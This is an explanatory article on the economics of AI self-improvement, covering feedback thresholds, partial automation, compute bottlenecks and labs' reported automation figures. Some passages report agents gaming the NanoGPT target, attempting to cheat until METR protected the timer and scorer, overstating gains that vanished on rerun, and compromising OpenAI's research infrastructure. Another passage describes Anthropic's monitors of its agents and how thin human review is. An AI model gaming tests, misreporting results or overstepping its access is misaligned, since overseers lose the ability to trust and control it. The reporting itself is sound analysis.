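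Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain (*e*^(16/6.5)).

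On these figures, AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. Survey respondents also reported the gain for their own work, but research needs chips as well. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, and costs reflect how much each input contributes, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3 per cent per ECI point.

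The threshold itself is no firmer. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. If research effort still triples, the results are:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
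| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent, and the same fourfold gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort instead grew fivefold each year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. The growth in research effort is uncertain because the laboratories don't publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much faster than the assumed rate, which comes from earlier data on staff and chips.

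The value of 6.5 also has a weakness. It comes from the effect of more training computation on a model's score, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Other research suggests that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so better algorithms and more computation may not be interchangeable.

The unknown link can also be estimated from spending. An older estimate implies that raising a model's capability by one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of it. If the gain is 30 per cent and a laboratory spends half its research budget on running AI researchers, its total research effort rises by 15 per cent. That is just short of the threshold, so the laboratory would have to spend slightly more than half to pass it. If the gain is only 15 per cent, even spending the whole budget this way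 would fall just short. The estimate combines two separate studies of older models, so the present value could be quite different.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of better models on research productivity to be growing. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could hide such a change. For example, if the first eight points made researchers 1.6 times as productive and the last eight a further 2.5 times, the total would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from about 6 to about 12 per cent. The average could therefore be below the threshold even if the recent figure is close to it.

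The calculation also leaves out the fact that more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so together they can pass the threshold even if the research loop alone does not. Progress would then accelerate partly because laboratories were buying more chips and data, so acceleration alone would not show that each improvement took less work.

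### Adding delay and growing difficulty

An improvement in AI can't speed up research until somebody has tested it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the feedback loop. His central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one that describes whether an epidemic grows:

*R* = (*χ* × *a*) ÷ *σ*.

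Here *a* is how much more productive an improvement could make later research, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system, and *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Even a good improvement lowers *χ* if it fails its tests or waits for human review. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle when *R* is above 1, and its effect gradually dies away when *R* is below 1.

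In the earlier example with AI researchers, *R* equals *r*. If capability is the logarithm of *A*, then *σ* equals *β* and the gain that gets through equals *λ*, so *R* = *λ*/*β*. Burtsev's formula is more general because all its terms can change as the technology advances.

The delay limits how fast the feedback can build up. If *R* is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, a small lead can grow by at most 20 per cent per cycle, so it needs almost two years to double. Adding researchers or chips can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher *R* can raise it. At first, a process with *R* above 1 may look the same as ordinary progress, and a large research budget can produce rapid progress with *R* below 1. A steep benchmark curve could come from either, so Burtsev recommends measuring the strength of the feedback and the growth in difficulty over several cycles.

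Growing difficulty can also end an acceleration that has already begun. Burtsev imagines a line of research in which progress, *x*, has a limit of 1 and *σ* = 2 ÷ (1 − *x*). Difficulty grows twice as fast halfway to the limit as at the start, and five times as fast at 80 per cent. In one scenario, *R* starts at 0.75 because only half of the potential gain reaches the next system. It rises to about 1.06 as the loop becomes more efficient, then falls back to about 0.75 by the halfway point. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

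In Burtsev's simulations, even this brief, weak acceleration cuts the time needed to go from the halfway point to 80 per cent of the limit from 72 years without feedback to about 12. With feedback five times as strong, it takes less than six months. He uses the two points to represent human-level AI and superintelligence, but the dates are not forecasts. He set the speed of ordinary research so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. He had no direct measurements of the strength of the feedback or the growth in difficulty, so he chose values to produce different kinds of trajectory.

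Burtsev also considers laboratories that learn from one another, as Hanson expected competitors to do. Suppose two equal laboratories each have an *R* of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Measuring the feedback inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on several.

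## Where automated improvement slows

A feedback loop weakens if AI can speed up only part of the research. Some tasks may still need people, experiments need chips, and results take time to check. As the automated part gets faster, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time.

### Automating part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over half of the work and does it in no time at all. The project then takes 50 days, so it runs twice as fast. Automating 75 per cent leaves 25 days, a speed-up of 4, and automating 90 per cent leaves 10 days, a speed-up of 10. In general,

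speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the automated share. Later steps are therefore worth more. Automating the first tenth of the work saves ten days and makes the project only 11 per cent faster. Going from 80 to 90 per cent also saves ten days, but it doubles the speed, because only 20 days were left.

The remaining tasks also tend to be the hardest to automate, since developers begin with the ones their models can already do. Suppose a laboratory is automating AI research itself, so that each gain in speed helps it automate more. Research runs twice as fast each time the remaining human work halves, so the worked example's *p* is 2. Going from 75 to 87.5 per cent automated takes less time than going from 50 to 75 only if it is less than twice as hard. If it is three times as hard, it takes 1.5 times as long, as in the worked example's rising series. So we can't tell whether the next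 step will be quick just from knowing that a laboratory has automated three-quarters of its research.

AI systems also need time to do their share of the work. If a project would take people 100 days and AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, those 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days. That is a speed-up of about 5, compared with 10 if AI's share took no time.

The formula may be too pessimistic in another way, because it assumes that a project needs every task in a fixed proportion. A laboratory can often do more of a cheap task and less of an expensive one, for example by trying many ideas instead of thinking hard about which to try. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution *s*, which expresses how well one task can make up for another. The greatest possible speed-up is then

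1 ÷ (1 − *a*)^(1/(1−*s*)).

When *s* is 0, this is the simple formula. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *s*, automating half of the work could make research up to 6 times as fast, and automating 90 per cent could raise that limit to more than 360 times.

Reaching those limits would take an unlimited supply of AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, automating more tasks leaves fewer AI researchers for each task. If they can do three times as much work as the human staff, research can become at most four times as fast, however many tasks they learn to do. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI learns new tasks quickly enough and its software also becomes efficient enough to run many more copies.

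Tadepalli estimates the return to research separately for learning new tasks and for efficiency. Both returns have to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimate is 3.45 for learning new tasks (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them, and published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

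The first estimate may be too high for the last stages of automation. The model assumes that a given percentage improvement in the technology always removes the same percentage of the remaining human tasks. Cutting the human share from 2 per cent to 1 would then take the same proportional improvement as cutting it from 50 to 25. If the last tasks are unusually hard, the return falls as automation advances. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need.

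### The apple-picking model

Some improvements may be out of an AI agent's reach however long it searches. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheaper than a human picker, but it can reach only the low branches. In their model,

apples left = *m* × *e*^(−*P*−*G*) + (1 − *m*) × *e*^(−*P*).

Here *m* is the share of apples that agents can reach. *P* is the amount spent on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples per unit of spending, and *G* is the same product for agents. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

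Suppose half of the possible improvements are easy to find, each $1,000 of human work finds about a tenth of those remaining, and agents find the easy ones ten times as fast per dollar. The table shows the share of improvements found.

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
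| $20,000 | 50% | 86% | 91% |

Agents do better than people on budgets below about $6,900, above which people do better. After one agent has spent $5,000, running an identical agent for another $5,000 finds only a further 0.3 per cent of the available improvements, compared with 24 per cent for a second $5,000 of human work.

The best mix spends the first $2,200 on agents and the rest on people. At the switch, another dollar picks the same number of apples either way. The $2,200 spent on agents does as much as $5,900 of human work, a saving of $3,700. A larger budget doesn't increase the saving, because agents in this model don't make later human work more productive. Each further $1,000 of human work still picks about a tenth of the remaining apples.

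A better AI model can find improvements that were too hard for earlier models, so each new generation brings another jump in progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because new models arrive often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. They leave out AI's help to human researchers, which could increase the rate at which people find improvements.

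In the recursive version of the model, the apples each robot picks make the next one taller. Suppose each extra unit of height brings two more apples within reach, and each apple adds 0.6 units to the next robot's height. Each gain in height is then 1.2 times the last, so a gain of 10 is followed by gains of 12 and 14.4. If the higher branches have only 1.5 apples per unit of height, the factor is 0.9, and a gain of 10 is followed by gains of 9 and 8.1. Whether agents can keep improving themselves therefore depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond their current reach, which nobody has measured.

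Early results are consistent with real but shallow gains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that together reduced the training time by roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these changes himself, but most were small adjustments to settings, and he did not consider them novel research.

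### How far agents got on NanoGPT

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how far such gains go on the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR compared agents and people by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more for the money below that budget, and people achieve more above it. In the apple-picking example, the horizon is $6,900. In interviews, two of the contest's most successful contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six improvements, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster. From these interviews and a language model's estimates for the other contributions, METR concluded that people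 need about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in training speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The human work needed to cut training time by 1 per cent stayed about level as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Contributors said their tools and intuition had improved but good ideas had become harder to find. In the terms of the worked example, *p* and *d* roughly cancelled out. Earlier improvements cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, but most of them borrowed techniques that other researchers had developed. METR doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range.

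Six AI models then worked on the contest's record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for computing and model use over five days. METR reran their solutions many times to check that the gains were real.

| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas, but these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. Some of the other ideas exploited the exact target, for example by stopping the training as soon as it reached the required score. The maintainer's favourite idea was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs.

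The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. Each model had only one run on one problem, and the starting record already contained some AI-made improvements. Experiments took up 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets, so a more economical set-up could reduce the cost considerably, though METR doubts that it would raise the largest speed-up the agents can find.

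The flattening curves support the apple-picking model, but they are not an independent test of it, because the same researchers worked on both. The study also found that the limit was higher for newer models. The older models found no improvements, while the newest found improvements worth a few thousand dollars of human work. The study did not measure what people can achieve with an agent's help, which may matter more than what agents do alone.

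Spending more is therefore no substitute for a more capable model. Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion from METR's data on separate tasks with a clear pass or fail, where agents were cheap on the tasks they could do. Relative to people, newer models cost no more than older ones on the longest tasks each could complete half the time. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of those tasks doubled about every three months.

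### Do more researchers need more chips?

An AI laboratory has to test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, a thousand AI researchers may achieve little more than a hundred people with the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far researchers can replace chips, measured as the elasticity of substitution between the two, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

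If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and progress accelerates when the return to research is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research output levels off no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory adds. Better software could then keep progress accelerating only if ideas became easier to find with each advance, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

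They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers.

| | Counting raw computation | Counting experiments near the size of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with wages | Fell | Rose |
| Share of spending | Rose | Rose |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Implication | Researchers and chips can replace each other | Researchers need experiments to be useful |

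The price of computation fell, but the amount used by the largest models grew faster. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it in place of other things. If they spend a larger share even though it has become more expensive, they probably can't do without it. The same spending on chips could therefore mean either, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

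The data can't settle which is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training its models, which makes the number of full-sized experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. An elasticity of −0.10 is also impossible in the economic model, although it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

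Better researchers can get more from each experiment. They can discard weak ideas before testing them, design one experiment to answer several questions, and use smaller experiments. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. AI could therefore ease the bottleneck by becoming better than people at such predictions.

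The NanoGPT contest suggests that researchers could use chips much better. The two contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In a single run, the agents could spend more than that on experiments and confirm a gain of about 1 per cent. But NanoGPT is tiny compared with a leading commercial model, and a method that works at its scale may not work at a larger one.

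### Improvements that pay only at large scale

Small experiments can also miss an important improvement altogether. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. Most made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted factor of 21.7, but together the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient because their effects partly overlapped.

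Much of the missing progress appeared when the researchers compared models of different sizes. Until 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Its replacement, the transformer, can process a whole passage at once. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the trend to the computation used for large models in 2023 gives a factor of 352 for an early kind of transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds a factor of 3.7.

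Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times at that scale. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of it. A laboratory with a small, fixed stock of chips would have gained much less from the same discoveries and might not have recognised their value. Some methods could even make small models worse while improving large ones.

The largest figures depend on extending trends from models with at most 29 million parameters, or adjustable values, to far larger ones. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change those figures considerably. The study also stops at 2023 and does not test improvements in training data or later methods for training models to reason.

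Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Laboratories were getting more chips every year, so they had good reason to look mainly for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

Slow progress at small scale in the past may partly reflect where researchers focused their efforts. The NanoGPT contest gives this explanation some support. People who set out to train a small model quickly made training about 33 times as fast in two years. The comparison is imperfect because the contest measures time, which also rewards faster use of the chips, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the amount of computation.

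### Growth spurts

AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show why this can produce a burst of progress that soon stops. Suppose training needs two processes whose computing costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂,

where *A* is the overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Let each part cost 50 units at first, and let AI improve only the second.

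| Improvement in the second part | Cost of the first part | Cost of the second part | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 times | 50 | 25 | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 50 | 5 | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 50 | 0.5 | 1.98 times |

The total improvement can never reach a factor of 2, because the first part still costs 50. The same arithmetic applies to partial automation, with computing cost in place of human time. At first, making the second part 1 per cent more efficient improves the whole by 0.5 per cent. Once the second part is ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent gain improves the whole by only about 0.09 per cent. A laboratory could therefore pass the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and later fall below it, even if its agents became no worse at finding improvements.

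Progress also slows when a part approaches a natural limit. If a program already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfecting its use of the chip can at most double its speed. Rapid progress can resume if AI becomes able to improve the neglected part. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as the software that runs finished models, and smaller gains in the basic design of new models.

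### When there is no automatic test

Checking whether a change helps takes effort even in the NanoGPT contest, where a training run lasts less than two minutes. The time varies by chance from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes will find some that look faster but aren't. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent and an agent tests 650 useless changes once each, the best will typically seem about 0.9 per cent faster. Averaging eight runs of each change reduces this false gain to about 0.3 per cent, but takes eight times as much computation. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both reported progress that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

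Agents can also learn to satisfy a test without doing what it is meant to measure. In early versions of the task, they tried to cheat, so METR put the timer and the scoring program where the agents could not edit them. Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO for the same reason.

A change to the training of a leading commercial model is much harder to check. Its effect may become clear only after a training run costing millions of dollars. Some research has no agreed score, so a person may have to judge whether a question is worth studying or whether an explanation is right. Faster agents then create a longer queue for human reviewers, whom Anthropic already describes as a bottleneck for code.

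Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas a week, one in a hundred works, and the laboratory can test 20. It finds one good idea every five weeks on average. Doubling the number of tests would double that rate, but proposing 10,000 ideas of the same quality would not change it. The economist Agrawal similarly finds that AI that generates scientific hypotheses may not bring gains without substantial investment in testing. Better judgement can also help. If the agents rank their ideas well enough that one in 20 of those tested works, the same 20 tests yield one good idea a week on average.

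Agents may therefore improve quickly at problems whose solutions are easy to test and more slowly at the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could make algorithms more efficient, and AI better at finding further efficiencies, without much improving abilities that are harder to measure. The gap might still close suddenly if a narrow system discovered a much better general method of learning while optimising for a benchmark.

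## What AI laboratories report as they automate their own research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish detailed figures on how much of their own research their models do. Most of these figures have risen steeply. Some measure output, some estimate the share of the work that AI does, and some give the time taken by a single task. None directly measures the effort that a whole step of self-improvement takes, so readers have to infer it.

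### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only the merged lines that it can trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines come from other programs rather than people.

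The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the remaining fifth could amount to 1.6 times an engineer's whole daily output in 2024 (8 × 0.2), so Claude's share could have risen without people writing any less. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

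Extra output doesn't always replace human work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so the company gained more reliable software but did not save four years of human work.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

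The size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. In the NanoGPT contest, where people had already been improving the program for two years, the best agent found a gain of only about 1.5 per cent. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same program. If they also had the same budget, the newer models achieved more with the same resources, which is part of Sunehag's criterion. But the criterion also requires each system to improve on itself, and the test doesn't measure how much work it took to build Mythos Preview.

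Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next, which people still mostly decide. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

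The selection favours the models because every moment came from a session that had gone off course. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A laboratory that handed over all such decisions would avoid some mistakes but could lose many good choices, so to save human work it would need to know in advance which decisions to hand over.

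### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, an estimate of the share of its research and development that Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale of automation levels developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
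| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or only assists | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

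Anthropic's own models therefore supplied both the evidence and the ratings. If the rating model tends to overestimate what Claude does, the 26 per cent is too high, although the rise since February could still be real. Outside researchers could check the figure by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to its employees', which may make such a check possible.

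An index based on levels can also rise much faster than AI's share of the work. Suppose AI does 45 per cent of the work on each of 100 equally large tasks, and a task counts as AI-led when AI does more than 50 per cent. If AI's share rises to 55 per cent on 26 of the tasks, the index rises from 0 to 26 per cent, but AI's share of the total work rises by only 2.6 percentage points. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work had reached at least AL3 by August, so a lot of it may have been close to the boundary with AL4.

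Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't make research much faster by itself. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and without supervision, the earlier formula would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it. The index doesn't measure either effect.

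In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If that was the average around the clock, they worked 720,000 hours a day, the same as 90,000 people working eight-hour days. This compares only hours, since an agent may spend many of them on attempts that fail.

People directly check only a tiny part of this work. An automated monitor examines every action before an agent takes it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 records for more automated review and sends about 50 of those to people. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents and still sent people 50 records a week, human checking per agent would halve. That would look like a reduction in effort even if 50 records were too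 few to check.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

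OpenAI's most useful figures are on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. According to Willison, the median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

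These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more productive agents must make a researcher to reduce the cost of research. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200. Adding $600 of model use raises this to $1,800, so the cost per result falls only if agents make the researcher more than 1.5 times as productive. With $7,000 of model use, the day costs $8,200 and the researcher has to become almost 7 times as productive. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of the chips that the experiments need.

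Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's working time. By August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Suppose a project that used to take 200 working days without agents now takes 100 days of human work. At the August ratio, it also takes 310 agent-days. Human work has halved and elapsed time has probably fallen too, but machine work has gone from nothing to more than the original human work. The share of OpenAI's research computation used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but after such a large increase it is hard to leave the agents out when counting effort.

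Agents also still need help. OpenAI used a classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

How often people intervene doesn't show how much human work remains, because an intervention may take one minute or two hours. Suppose a task would take a person six hours. With an agent, the person spends 90 minutes giving instructions, stepping in and checking the result, and then does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The agent saves human work on average if it succeeds more than one time in four. A laboratory can therefore save a lot of human work with agents that often need help, even though it can't yet let them work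 unsupervised.

OpenAI is also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the increase is not due to the agents alone. Two less direct signs are that researchers post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels and that one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning still accounts for very little of what the agents write.

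Faster research can also cause its own delays. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for models of Astra's class fell by a further 59 per cent. Researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. Work on the most advanced model therefore slowed, while total computation stayed about the same.

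### AlphaEvolve and the way back into the loop

More code and more experiments speed up later research only if they improve the tools that researchers use. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is one of the clearest examples of such an improvement. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. This process resembles the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve edits other programs and not itself.

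Google DeepMind reported gains in several parts of the company's computing:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average |
| A matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster |
| Gemini's total training time, as a result | 1% shorter |
| A kernel for the attention step in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
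| An arithmetic circuit for a future TPU chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic calculation on a chip very quickly. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and Google trains later versions of Gemini with the faster kernel, so these gains return to the system that produced them. AlphaEvolve also saved human effort by replacing weeks of specialists' work on kernels with days of automated experiments.

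The return is modest. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If this shortens training by 1 per cent, the kernel originally took up only about 5 per cent of training time. Even eliminating that time entirely would shorten training by only about 5 per cent, so the next large gain has to come from another part. If each round cut training time by 1 per cent of what remained, halving it would take 69 rounds. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that the loop took months to complete.

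AlphaEvolve meets the first of Sunehag's conditions if a later Gemini model depends on the faster kernel. It is harder to say whether a later AlphaEvolve then needs less work for a comparable improvement. A better Gemini model might well find improvements faster, but most of the improvement from one Gemini model to the next comes from people's work and more computation.

Some companies make larger claims with less evidence. In March 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and claimed that the model had improved its own scaffold and done much of its reinforcement-learning research. Tom's Hardware notes that the benchmarks behind these claims were internal and that nobody had replicated them.

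### Is research itself speeding up?

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes how the technologist and writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Naam thinks the figures show that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. He also expects diminishing returns, with each increase in capability speeding up research by less and further progress requiring exponentially more money and computation.

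Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The earlier ECI calculation agrees with the lower end of his range. When it included chips as well as people, it put the gain at 3 per cent per point, a fifth of the 15 per cent required. With the staff's estimate of 9 per cent, the feedback would need to be less than twice as strong. Most of the disagreement about how close the threshold is therefore comes from different estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

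A recent METR report on Anthropic, quoted by Noahpinion, contradicts Naam's view of the present trend. Using unpublished company data, METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

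Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Both findings can be true if AI is the main cause of a speed-up smaller than a doubling.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas measured effort in money. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress can speed up even as each unit of it becomes more expensive. For example, if a laboratory gains 10 ECI points in a year for $1 billion and 15 points the next year for $3 billion, its progress is 50% faster, but each point costs $200 million instead of $100 million.

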